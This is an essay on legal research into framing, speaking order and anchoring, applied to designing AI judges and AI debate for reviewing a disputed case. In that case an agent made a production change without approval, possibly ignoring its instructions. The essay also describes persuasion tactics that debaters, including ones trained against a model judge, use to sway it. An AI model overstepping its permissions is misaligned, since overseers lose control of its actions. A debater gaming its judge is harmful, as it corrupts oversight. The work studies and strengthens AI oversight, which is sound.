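The experiment varied how easily people could assemble the evidence but not the issue, since every student chose between the same two verdicts. This limitation matters for the production change because the two sides tell the same story but disagree over which category it belongs in. Pennington and Hastie's earlier interviews found that jurors who reached different verdicts had built different stories, but had not understood the verdict categories differently or applied different criteria. Those jurors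 therefore disagreed mainly at the first stage, whereas the dispute over the production change arises at the second and third.

The stages can affect each other, though. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, describe jurors struggling with an instruction that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat". The jurors worked out its meaning by imagining what the defendant could have done before the fatal fight. Many concluded that he should never have been there and had therefore lost his right to self-defence, which is wrong in law. The story had changed what they thought the rule required. Similarly, if the accusing side describes an agent that kept ignoring its instructions, the judge could come to read "acceptable" as "obedient".

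People who are given criteria may not use them. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story*, reports a study in which twenty students thought aloud about whether a company should pay punitive damages. They had the judge's instructions, which set out the legal elements they needed to find. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, three organised their thinking by the legal elements, and only one fully considered every element. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, argues that the story model is incomplete because jurors mix narrative with more analytic reasoning. Even so, designers shouldn't assume that a rubric in the prompt determines how an AI judge frames a case.

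### What an opening statement can fix

Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) tested how much it matters whether an opening statement is full or brief. According to *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (Diamond, Casper and colleagues, 1996), each lawyer either previewed the evidence in detail or said very little. The prosecutor's brief version introduced the parties and promised that the evidence would be convincing.

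When the prosecutor gave a full preview, mock jurors generally favoured the prosecution early in the trial and continued to favour it. When the preview was brief, they leaned towards the defence, but Diamond and colleagues report that this lasted only if the defence's opening was also brief. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the first full account wins.

The experiment varied how full the openings were, but not when they were given. In some courts the defence may delay its opening until the prosecution has presented its evidence. *The Science of Advocacy*, by Penrod, Linz and colleagues, discusses whether the defence should wait, but it draws on general research into persuasion, whose findings are mixed.

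Jurors who keep their early leaning may have interpreted the testimony in the terms the prosecutor gave them. But as Diamond and colleagues observe, jurors also have no reason to change their minds if the opening statement was an accurate preview. We can't tell from the pattern of verdicts which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to an older study by Weld and Danzig (1940), summarised in The Jury Expert's *The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011). It found that jurors in a civil trial made up their minds early, and that later testimony only made them more or less certain.

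Trial manuals have greatly exaggerated such findings. Diamond and colleagues quote one manual's unsourced claim that up to 80 or 90% of jurors reach their final verdict by the end of the opening statements. They tested the claim with 126 people called for jury service, who watched a recorded death-penalty hearing and gave a provisional vote after each stage. About two thirds never changed the vote they gave after the prosecutor's opening, and another 4% settled after the defence's. The remaining 30% changed later. Some changed back, so 18% finished on a different side from the one they had taken after the openings. Counting changes in confidence as well, 94% shifted at some point after the openings. The study didn't compare different openings, so it can't show what effect they had, but it does show that the evidence still mattered.

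Park, Feigenson and Cheng tested whether opening statements change how people take in later evidence by asking them about that evidence. They used a simplified version of a real case in which a police officer had shot an unarmed driver during a traffic stop. Students read opening statements that either described the officer's body-camera video in partisan terms or didn't mention it, and then watched 40 seconds of the video. The descriptions changed what students reported seeing on six of eight factual points, including points on which the video was clear. When the prosecution had described the video, students were more likely to agree that the officer was already aiming at the driver's head before the driver reached to put the key in the ignition, which the video shows is false.

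The verdicts didn't change, perhaps because 89.5% of students who read no partisan opening already found the officer guilty of murder. The prosecution's description did make students hold the officer more responsible for the death.

A question can have a similar effect after people have seen the evidence. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "hit" or "contacted" each other, among other verbs. Estimates were about nine miles an hour higher for "smashed" than for "contacted". In a second experiment, 32% of those asked with "smashed" said a week later that they had seen broken glass, against 14% of those asked with "hit", though there was none. Courts in the United States generally don't let lawyers ask friendly witnesses such leading questions.

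These experiments concern facts that a recording can settle. Griffin gives an example closer to framing, from the trial of Mark Jensen in Wisconsin for murdering his wife Julie. Before she died, Julie Jensen gave a neighbour a letter naming her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution presented it as the words of a frightened woman. The defence said she was depressed, planned to kill herself and wrote the letter to make her husband look guilty of murder. Griffin thinks the letter arguably fits either story. The jurors read it as the prosecution did, and one called it a "clear road map" to conviction.

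The prosecution's frame hadn't captured everyone from the start, since an early vote was split and the jury deliberated for 32 hours. Nor can one case show that the letter would have looked different under another opening. (Courts later set the conviction aside because of the letter, and in 2023 a second jury convicted Jensen without seeing it.)

The opponent's response also matters. In another experiment from 1981, which Diamond and colleagues describe, Pyszczynski and colleagues had a defence lawyer promise an alibi witness who never appeared. The promise made mock jurors less inclined to convict, but this advantage disappeared when the prosecutor pointed out that the witness hadn't come. A detailed opening is therefore risky. Hastie and Pennington make the same point about the Simpson murder trial, where the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation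 and the defence then exposed many small inconsistencies in it.

A first speaker who says only that the production change is "about permissions" runs less of this risk, because they have promised nothing that the evidence could contradict.

### When a party writes the court's words

Parties also state the issues in writing. Anyone who asks the US Supreme Court to hear a case must begin with the "questions presented". Under the Court's rules, these should be short and not argumentative, and the Court will consider only those questions and any others fairly included in them. The side that lost in the lower court therefore writes the first draft of the issue, and its main freedom is how broadly to state it. The other side can object or offer its own version, and the Court can rewrite the question.

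The US Supreme Court narrowed the petitioners' question in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. They had asked whether the government may prevent ordinary, law-abiding citizens from carrying handguns outside the home for self-defence. In 2021 the Court agreed to decide only whether New York had violated the Second Amendment by denying their licence applications. Its 2022 ruling nevertheless held that there is a right to carry a handgun in public for self-defence, which comes close to answering their original question. The justices might have reached that ruling from either wording, but the case shows that a narrower question doesn't by itself keep the judge's reasoning narrow.

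Scholars have looked for the parties' influence in the opinions themselves. Pamela Corley ran plagiarism software on Supreme Court majority opinions and the parties' briefs. She found a connection between the language of the opinions and the briefs, according to the abstract of her 2008 paper, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Do Supreme Court Opinions Borrow from the Briefs*. ABA Journal's *Study Shows When Justices Use Parties' Words in Their Own Opinions* puts the borrowing at about 10 percent for opinions from 2002 to 2004. Adam Feldman later searched almost 10,000 briefs, covering 1946 to 2014, for passages of at least six words that closely matched an opinion. He told The New York Times in 2015 that justices were accepting "ways of framing opinions that are not their own".

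Matching words are weak evidence for that conclusion. A justice may copy a sentence from a brief because it states the law correctly, and would have made the same point less neatly without the brief. Collins, Corley and Hamner, in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, studied briefs from outside groups with an interest in a case. They found that the quality of a brief's argument was one of the main things that determined how much of the brief's language the justices used.

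The brief and the opinion may also share a source. Corley, Collins and Calvin (2011) found in *Lower Court Influence on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* that the justices systematically borrow from the rulings they review, and briefs can quote those rulings too. To show that a brief influenced an opinion, we would need to know what the opinion would have said if the brief had stated the issue differently.

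The measure can also miss influence, because a judge can adopt a party's whole account of what the case is about without repeating six of its words in a row. Someone auditing a model judge should therefore be cautious about treating copied wording, or its absence, as evidence of whether a party's framing swayed the judge.

Trial judges sometimes go further and ask the winning side to draft the court's findings. The leading ruling is *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). Four men and one woman interviewed candidates for recreation director of a small city in North Carolina. The men chose a 24-year-old with a new degree in physical education, and the woman voted for Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher and the only woman to apply. Anderson sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that Anderson had won and asked her lawyer to draft detailed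 findings.

The appeal court disliked this procedure and overturned the decision, but the Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It repeated its past criticism of judges who adopt a party's findings word for word, but thought this judge had done enough to make the findings his own. He had set out the essential findings before Anderson's lawyer wrote the draft, the city had objected to the draft at length, and the final version differed considerably from it in organisation and content.

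Appeals courts still differ over how suspicious to be. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (1996) noted that several other appeals courts consider a trial judge's lack of personal attention, and described its own approach as even more critical.

The dispute over who was better qualified comes even closer to framing capture. Nobody seriously contested the candidates' backgrounds, but the city had never precisely defined the job. The trial judge thought the job was to run a broad recreation programme for residents of all ages, which favoured Anderson's varied experience. The appeal court thought it was basically an athletics job, which favoured the physical education graduate. The Supreme Court found neither view illogical or implausible. The trial judge's view prevailed because an appeal court may reject a finding of fact only when it is clearly erroneous.

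An AI review system with an appeal stage could work the same way. If the second judge checks only whether the first judge's verdict was reasonable, it will uphold a verdict based on either permissions or outcomes, so the first judge's frame will determine the final result.

### Drafting the issue statement for an AI judge

The redrafted review form takes the issue from the company's policy, but the policy may be vague or silent, as Bessemer City was about the duties of its recreation director. If nobody is responsible for stating the issue then, the debate's first speaker will in effect do it.

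The Anderson ruling suggests a sequence for those cases. The judge reads the policy, the user's original instructions and the undisputed facts, but neither side's speech, and writes a one-sentence issue statement with the passage that supports it. Each side may then object once, offering its own wording and a source for it, without seeing the other side's objection. The judge issues a final statement and explains why it accepted or rejected each objection before the debate begins. This takes up to four extra model calls per case. None of the court studies tested it, and although the Supreme Court treated similar steps as reassuring, that doesn't show that they work.

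**The judge should draft first.** In Anderson, the judge wrote a memorandum before the party wrote its draft. A company can get the same protection by saving the judge's first statement before either debater sees it. The Supreme Court was also reassured by how much the judge had rewritten the party's draft, but rewriting is less reassuring from a language model, which can rephrase a debater's draft in seconds without reconsidering anything.

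Drafting first is also risky, because the judge may bring in a frame from its training or from the way someone wrote up the incident, and the debaters' objections are the only check on that. A study of trial judges gives some support for stating the issue early, though it covered only four judges, too few to settle the question. When Hastie and Pennington watched them work through two of their experimental cases, the judges already knew what the law required for each verdict and looked for evidence on those points as they went along.

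**The respondent needs a real chance to contest the statement of the issue.** The missing alibi witness shows that an opponent's reply can cancel an advantage gained in the opening, at least when the opponent has something to point to. A respondent objecting to the frame could point to the user's instruction to stop the timeouts or a line in the policy about harm to customers. The debate's rules should also say that contesting the issue isn't the kind of change of answer that Irving and colleagues would penalise.

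Objecting to the stated issue should be optional. Hastie cites research in which a weak defence story produced more guilty verdicts than no defence story. A respondent with no good alternative frame may be better off accepting the issue and arguing within it than inventing a weak frame just to complete the form.

The final verdict has to answer the final statement of the issue. A court can narrow the question and still write a broad answer, as *Bruen* shows. A reviewer, or a second model given only the issue statement and the judge's reasons, can check whether the two match. If the stated issue is whether the change harmed anyone, but the reasons are based on the missing approval, the judge has decided a different case and should redo the review.

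## Who speaks first or last: evidence from courts

At the end of a criminal trial in a US federal court, the prosecution argues, the defence answers and the prosecution replies. In Germany the defendant has the last word, and if the prosecution responds to the defence lawyer's closing speech, the lawyer may speak again. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (*Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, 2017) point out that the German rule rests on an intuition that the last thing a judge hears has the most influence.

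Psychologists have disagreed about that intuition for a century. Lund (1925) found that the first side to argue had the advantage (a *primacy effect*). Weld and Roff (1938) found a *recency effect* in a mock trial, where the last piece of evidence weighed most. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, quote a 1967 review that listed only "an assortment of miscellaneous variables", some favouring the first side and some the last.

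Part of the confusion arises because researchers varied different things. Some reversed the order of the evidence, some the order of the speeches, and some the order of two numbers. Hardly any changed what the dispute was about, so their results concern speaking order and anchors more than frames.

### Why the last item can win

The best-known explanation is the belief-adjustment model of Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in which people hold a current belief and adjust it as each new item arrives. For evidence that counts for or against a claim, the formula is:

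*Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ · s(xₖ)*

Here *Sₖ₋₁* is the judge's belief before the new item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Sₖ* is the belief after it. The strength of the item, *s(xₖ)*, runs from −1 to +1. The weight *wₖ* is *α · Sₖ₋₁* for negative evidence and *β · (1 − Sₖ₋₁)* for positive evidence, where *α* and *β* measure how sensitive the judge is to each kind. Both equal 1 for a fully sensitive judge.

The weights create a contrast effect. The stronger a belief is, the more it falls after negative information and the less it rises after positive information (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

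Suppose a fully sensitive judge starts at 0.5, undecided about whether the agent's production change was acceptable. The defending side's evidence has a strength of +0.5, and the accusing side's evidence has a strength of −0.5.

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, then negative | 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.75 − (0.75 × 0.5) = **0.375** |
| Negative, then positive | 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25 | 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.5) = **0.625** |

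The evidence is equally strong on both sides, but whoever presents last wins. The first item moves the judge's belief by 0.25, and the second moves it back by 0.375 because the belief has already shifted away from the side the second item supports.

With full sensitivity, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, wherever the judge starts. Here that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If both items had a strength of 0.2, the gap would be 0.04, which few experiments could detect. If both items favour the same side, the order makes no difference.

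*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. Recency effects appeared when the evidence conflicted, and they were larger when the items differed more in strength. They persisted despite training meant to help people understand the task.

The model doesn't tell us that real judges behave this way, and its predictions change with the task.

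### One verdict or a running score

Hogarth and Einhorn expected the first item to have the most influence in short, simple tasks where the judge gives a single verdict at the end. Such a judge forms an early impression and adjusts it once for everything that follows, and that adjustment can easily be too small. For complicated or unfamiliar material they expected recency again, even with a single verdict, because people who can't hold all the evidence in mind would resort to updating their judgment as they go.

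Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) varied when mock jurors gave their opinion. According to Engel and colleagues, jurors who assessed the probability of guilt after each new piece of evidence always showed a recency effect. Those who gave one assessment at the end showed it only if they had also received background information on the case. Perhaps the background gave them more to keep in mind, which would fit the model, but the result doesn't establish this explanation.

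In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado ran a similar comparison with 159 people. Everyone read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, loosely based on the Sally Clark case. One group judged each piece as it came, while the other judged each set of four as a whole.

Those who judged the evidence piece by piece estimated the probability of guilt at 0.67 on average when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence's did. Their verdicts shifted in the same direction. Among those who judged whole sets, order made no significant difference to estimates or verdicts.

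In a follow-up that combined the two procedures, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's all at once. It again found no recency effect, though it may have missed a small one, since the estimates were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last. Still, the comparison suggests that the last side gains most when the judge re-scores the case after each of that side's points.

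This result fits poorly with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts a recency effect in complicated cases whichever way people respond. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judge all the evidence together may build a story from it, as in the story model, so its order matters less. They also acknowledge that their case may have been too simple to overload anyone.

The experiments by Engel and colleagues are harder to explain that way. Mock jurors read twelve pieces of information about an employee accused of robbing the company safe, and could not go back to reread any of them. In the second experiment, with 332 people, putting the exculpatory evidence last lowered the share of guilty verdicts by about 10 percentage points compared with a mixed order, and putting the incriminating evidence last raised it by almost 15.

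About half of these jurors didn't have to state any opinion until the end, and the recency effect was no different for them. Asking only for a final verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the order of evidence stops mattering. The ban on going back may have made the latest evidence so powerful, but the researchers didn't test that.

Recent studies that reorder evidence mostly support recency, with important exceptions. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a case about a murdered taxi driver. The researchers had publicly predicted a primacy effect before collecting the data. They instead found a recency effect, but only in the students' ratings of how likely the suspect was to be guilty, not in conviction rates.

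*Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025) describes an older experiment that found a much smaller effect. The estimated probability of guilt was 0.72 when a strong prosecution case came before a weak defence and 0.75 when the defence came first. The belief-adjustment model also predicts a small gap when one side's evidence is weak.

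Professional training doesn't seem to protect against order effects. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of real cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people, and found these effects in every group. People also evaluated a piece of evidence more extremely if they had just evaluated an opposing piece than if they had only read the opposing piece. That fits Qiao and Lagnado's finding that frequent scoring strengthens the influence of the latest evidence.

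The effect also appears outside legal cases. In a persuasion experiment from *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), two speakers with opposite biases each showed people one piece of evidence about the lengths of some sticks. People gave more weight to the piece they saw second.

### How an early lead bends later evidence

A judge who already favours one side may not read the next item neutrally, so going first may help a speaker despite the recency effect. The belief-adjustment model does not account for this because it treats the strength of each item as fixed.

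Carlson and Russo (2001) found that mock jurors who had formed a tentative verdict interpreted the same evidence as more consistent with that verdict, according to a summary by Wojciechowski and colleagues. Psychologists call this *predecisional distortion* because it happens before the person has decided.

In the production case, the agent listed its change in its own report. A judge who already leans towards acquittal may take this as a sign of good faith, while one who leans towards conviction may take it as an admission. If each reading then strengthens the judge's existing leaning, the side favoured early has an advantage that later evidence doesn't correct.

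In the earlier example, the judge's belief was 0.75 after the positive item. If that lead makes the judge read the opposing evidence as −0.2 instead of −0.5, the final belief is 0.6. In the reverse order, the same distortion gives 0.4, so the first speaker wins both times. Both orders give the same final belief when the judge reads evidence of strength 0.5 as one third. Stronger distortion produces primacy, while weaker distortion leaves the advantage with the last speaker.

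Both effects can therefore occur in the same judge. Charman and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern with DNA evidence and an alibi. Maegherman and colleagues report that the first piece affected how people evaluated the second, while the last piece influenced their overall view of guilt more. An auditor who sees no order effect in the verdicts can't conclude that the judge evaluated each piece fairly, because the two biases may have cancelled out.

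Engel and colleagues measured the distortion as well as the order effect. Before learning about the case, their mock jurors rated similar evidence in everyday stories, such as how strongly a witness's confidence suggested that a particular colleague had brought some flowers. After giving their verdict, they rated the evidence in the case itself. On an 11-point scale, their ratings had moved about half a point towards the verdict they gave.

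This shift was the same size in every order, and the side that spoke last still won. The shift was also measured after the verdict, so some of it may have come from people justifying a decision they had already made.

Whether the jurors had to state a leaning halfway through also made no difference. In the researchers' statistical model, 60.5% of those who had seen only incriminating evidence leaned towards conviction, compared with 11.9% of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. After seeing all the evidence, however, jurors who had started with the exculpating evidence gave a higher probability of guilt (64.1%) than those who had started with the incriminating evidence (53.3%).

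Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for a one-sided start. That may be too generous, since the jurors were bound to shift once they heard the other side, and they shifted so far that the side they heard last had the advantage. But the result counts against the idea that saying a provisional verdict aloud makes people stick to it.

Individual leanings still predicted the outcome. Jurors who leaned towards conviction halfway through gave final estimates of guilt about 24 points higher than jurors who had seen the evidence in the same order but leaned the other way. The early leaning may have biased how they interpreted the later evidence, or some jurors may have found the whole case more convincing.

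This research also differs from a contested trial. Marshall (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, notes that experiments on distortion have traditionally left out persuasion. In a trial, the advocate who speaks first tries to create an early lead, and the one who speaks second tries to break it.

Engel and colleagues summarise several older experiments that varied the timing of the advocates' speeches instead of the evidence, which brings them closer to framing. Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985) found that the defence did better by making its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. Kassin and colleagues (1990) showed people an ambiguous piece of evidence and had one side explain it either before or after they saw it. People who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more when the explanation came first, and people who don't were influenced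 more when it came afterwards.

Insko (1962) varied whether each side's statement dealt with the evidence against it. In one comparison, only the last speaker addressed the opposing evidence, and the last speaker won. The first speaker won in another comparison, where jurors knew from the start that the case was disputed and only the first speaker addressed the opposing evidence. The content of the statements therefore probably mattered more than the speaking order.

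### The prosecutor's demand moves the defence too

A prosecutor in a German court ends by demanding a particular sentence. The defence then recommends its own, and the judge decides. The prosecutor's demand can anchor the judge's decision, but the defence also hears it before making its recommendation.

*The last word in court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) tested whether a prosecutor's sentencing demand influences the defence. According to *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), defence lawyers read a file on an alleged rape, the relevant law, and a prosecutor's demand for either 12 or 34 months. Their own recommendations ranged from acquittal to 30 months, and those who had seen the higher demand recommended longer sentences.

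None of the lawyers said they had tried to move towards the prosecutor's demand. They described strategies such as asking for the lowest possible sentence or pressing for acquittal. Englich takes this as evidence of an unintended bias. The lawyers might also have inferred, without thinking of it as a strategy, that a 34-month demand meant a more serious case.

In the second part, another group of judges and prosecutors took the role of trial judge. Each saw the same file, the prosecutor's demand, and a recommendation that one of the defence lawyers had written after seeing that demand. Their sentences also moved towards the prosecutor's figure, and further analysis suggested that most of this shift came through the defence's recommendation. In the 2005 paper, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack more cautiously describe the defence's recommendation as a partial explanation of the prosecutor's influence.

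Experience with criminal cases did not significantly change the size of the effect. It did make people more confident, but their confidence was unrelated to how much the demand had influenced them.

Suppose the production case ends with a severity score out of 10, and the accusing side opens by asking for 9. The respondent, who would otherwise have asked for 2, now asks for 4. A judge who splits the difference arrives at 6.5 instead of 5.5. The accusing side gains a point even though the judge weighs both sides equally, because the respondent had already raised their request.

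Englich favours the explanation that people test whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that support it. In a related experiment, legal professionals rolled secretly loaded dice to set the prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case, then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory arguments as fast as they could. Those who rolled the higher demand recognised the incriminating words much more quickly than those who rolled the lower one. If Englich's explanation is right, making people think of reasons against the anchor should weaken its effect.

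Advocates may be influenced by their role as well as by the first figure. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, found that playing a defence lawyer or prosecutor biased people's predictions of how the court would rule. The bias persisted after they had given up the role, even when accurate predictions would earn them substantial money. A defence lawyer may therefore be pulled towards both the client's side and the prosecutor's demand, and the experiments don't show which pull is stronger.

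### Two demands and no order effect

Englich argued that defendants might be better off if the defence could speak first. Two experiments by Englich and Rost, summarised in the 2006 review, supported this. In a rape case, judges gave lower sentences when the defence's demand came before the prosecution's, although both demands stayed the same. In a shoplifting case, the size of the prosecutor's demand affected the sentence only when the prosecutor went first.

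Imhoff and Nickolaus ran a larger test and registered their predictions in advance. They gave 475 German law students the file on a killing in a bar, with police and medical reports, witness statements and both closing speeches. Everyone learned that the crime was manslaughter and that the defendant was responsible, so they only had to decide the length of the prison sentence. The researchers varied the sentence each side demanded and which side's demand came first.

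| Prosecution's and defence's demands (months) | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|
| 105 and 75 | 89.46 | 87.93 |
| 153 and 75 | 102.86 | 102.63 |
| 153 and 27 | 84.65 | 85.77 |

The average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months when the prosecution asked for 48 months more, and fell by 17 to 18 months when the defence asked for 48 months less.

The order of the demands made almost no difference to the sentences. The group that heard a demand for 153 months and then one for 27 gave the lowest average sentence of all, so the first demand didn't dominate. The last demand didn't dominate either, because moving the prosecution's 153 months to the end didn't raise the sentences.

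By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, putting the prosecution first added about 0.2 months to the average sentence across the three pairs of demands, with a margin of error of roughly four and a half months either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest order effect, but such an effect would be much smaller than that of the demands themselves.

This study deserves more weight than the experiments with Rost because it was preregistered, used realistic materials and, unlike many earlier anchoring studies, did not make people rate a demand as too high or too low before passing sentence. However, the students could turn back to the first demand, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend that choice by arguing that German judges have both demands in their notes when they decide.

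### Did each demand pull different people?

Sentences varied more when the demands were further apart. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, was 14 to 21 months when the demands differed by 30 months and 28 to 31 months when they differed by 126. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students started from the high demand and others from the low one, so the compromise existed only in the group's average.

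The wider spread shows that the students weren't all applying the same formula. If they had all taken the midpoint, demands of 105 and 75 should have produced the same spread as demands of 153 and 27, since the midpoint is 90 both times.

But the students' sentences varied too little to fit the simplest version of the researchers' reading, in which each student adopted one side's demand. If about half had chosen the prosecution's 153 months and the rest the defence's 27, the standard deviation would have been about 63 months, twice what the researchers found. Students must have moved a long way from whichever demand they started with, or taken both into account.

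Another explanation is that everyone combined the demands but weighed them differently. One student might give the prosecution's demand 60% of the weight and another 30%. Their sentences would then differ more as the gap between the demands grew, even though both students had considered both sides. A wide gap might also make people less sure what the right sentence is.

The distribution of sentences could help separate these explanations. Two clusters, one nearer each demand, would favour the idea that different people followed different anchors, while a single broad cluster would favour the idea that they gave the demands different weights. A better test would have the same students sentence many cases, to show whether each person consistently follows one side.

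On any of these explanations, a defendant's outcome can depend on chance even when the average is stable. A designer who runs a thousand reviews and finds that order doesn't change the mean score should also check whether extreme demands make individual scores less predictable.

### When following the number is reasonable

Imhoff and Nickolaus raise an objection to calling any of this a bias. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer both know the law and the case, so a judge may have good reason to treat their demands as evidence about the right sentence. A judge may also treat the prosecution's demand as the highest plausible sentence, and move towards the defence's demand to reach a result both sides can accept.

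The dice experiment is the best evidence against this. A dice roll carries no information about shoplifting, yet the legal professionals who rolled a high demand gave longer sentences than those who rolled a low one. Afterwards, 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision. However, Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a later study by Glöckner and Englich (2015) in which relevant demands had an effect but clearly irrelevant ones did not. The irrational part of courtroom anchoring may therefore be smaller than the dice experiment suggests.

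A judge can learn more from a demand made by an official who must justify similar demands across many cases than from one made by a debater rewarded only for winning. The same is true of the choice of a frame.

Imhoff and Nickolaus found no order effect, but they wrote the defence's demand themselves and kept it the same whether the defence spoke first or second. This isolated the effect on the judge. It also meant that the study could not test whether the first demand changes what the defence asks for, as Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had found.

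Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced lawyers would be swayed so easily by the prosecutor's anchor, but the earlier experiment tested defence lawyers and found that they were. Both results can be right. In Imhoff and Nickolaus's statistical model, each extra month in the defence's demand added about 0.37 months to the sentence. If hearing the prosecution first led the defence to ask for a year more, the sentence would be about four months longer, even if the judge was indifferent to speaking order.

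## Setting the speaking order in an AI debate

Courts have an established speaking order, but the designer of an AI debate has to choose one. The designer could correct for the advantage of speaking in a particular position if it were always the same position, but it has varied between experiments. In one experiment, people judging short debates favoured the first speaker. Model judges have mostly favoured the last speaker, and AI agents arguing without a judge tend to give in to whoever spoke first.

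### Four stories and a first-speaker advantage

The evidence for the first speaker comes from Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates. They recruited 400 people online and kept 369, dropping those who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Each person read one debate in which two AIs accused different suspects, then chose the side they thought had named the culprit. Participants earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they chose correctly.

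Each debate had six speeches. Both sides retold the story, then both made their accusation, and then both gave a rebuttal. The researchers generated 17 debates for each of four stories, 68 in all. In one of the 17, neither side used a persuasive tactic. In the other 16, one side used a tactic in its accusation and rebuttal. These tactics included padding the case with an extra reason, describing ordinary evidence in technical language, and relying on a logical fallacy.

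The fourth tactic, which the researchers call anchoring, is the closest to framing. The debater picks a point from its own opening and measures everything else against it. In the production case, the accusing side might concede that nothing broke, then ask whether that outweighs the missing approval. This answers the defending side's evidence while making the missing approval the standard for judging it.

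People chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when it used one of the four tactics and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. Half of that gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side using a tactic (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but only 74 people read an anchoring debate. The interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4, so the true effect could be zero or twice the estimate. None of the four tactics had a significant effect by itself.

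Even the pooled figure probably overstates what such tactics usually achieve. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues gave them to six model judges and kept only those in which the tactic moved at least one judge towards the side using it and moved none away. This reasonably imitates a debater that has trained against a judge, since training would select for the same thing, but it doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary rhetoric.

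After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased. The 88 who correctly named the side using the tactic had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising the tactic may have protected them from it, but people who have just rejected a side may also be more likely to call it biased. Almost half of those who read a plain debate also reported bias.

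Spotting the tactic didn't help judges find the culprit. Those who spotted it were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those who didn't. The researchers had assigned the tactic equally often to the true and false sides, so judges couldn't find the truth by distrusting whoever used it.

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of this. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, with the other 59% choosing the first speaker. In the plain debates, accuracy was 75% and 32%, so the first speaker won 75% and 68% of the time.

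The speaking order never changed within any of the four stories. For example, the same side opened all 17 debates about the missing quarterback.

| Story | The first speaker accused | People who chose the first speaker | Model judges who did so in the plain debate | Website readers' votes for the same suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | The culprit | 72% | 3 of 6 | 84% |
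| *The Diamond Necklace* | The culprit | 66% | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | An innocent suspect | 71% | 3 of 6 | 42% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | An innocent suspect | 49% | 1 of 6 | 14% |

(The third column covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column comes from a mystery website whose readers had voted on the full stories. It gives the share of guilty votes that went to the first speaker's suspect, out of the votes for the two suspects in the debate.)

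Comparing 63% with 41% therefore means comparing the first two stories with the last two. Stories can differ that much even if speaking order has no effect. The true side spoke second in both of the last two, yet 51% of people found the culprit in the trophy story and only 29% in the briefcase story. The significance test treated the 369 verdicts as independent, but for this question the experiment has only four cases. The first speaker clearly won three of them. If order had no effect and each story had a stronger side, the stronger side would speak first in all three about one time in eight.

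The last two columns make luck a less likely explanation. Averaged over the four stories, the first speaker's suspect got 48% of the website votes, so the stories themselves didn't favour the first speaker. Among people who read the debates, that suspect's average share was about 65%.

The generated speeches might still have given the first speaker better material than the story did. But the six model judges, reading the same four plain debates, chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, while people did so in 51 of 72. The models may have had their own preference for one speaking position, and 24 verdicts is a small sample. A first-speaker advantage among the human readers is plausible, but this design can't measure its size.

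Liu and colleagues could have run a better test with almost no extra work by reversing the order of the speakers in each debate and showing that version to half of the readers. The text would not have needed rewriting, because the debaters wrote their accusations independently and their rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation instead of the opponent's actual words.

### Which speeches can change places

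In any simultaneous debate, both second-round speeches answer the first round and neither refers to the other, so the transcript makes sense whichever one the judge reads first. Khan and colleagues could therefore run each judgment in both orders. The words stay the same, so if the verdict changes more often than it would on identical input, the order is responsible.

Swapping the speeches in a sequential debate would put the respondent's rebuttal before the claim it answers, so reversing the order requires holding the debate again with the other side opening. The speeches then change too, and a different verdict may reflect a better or worse argument rather than the new order.

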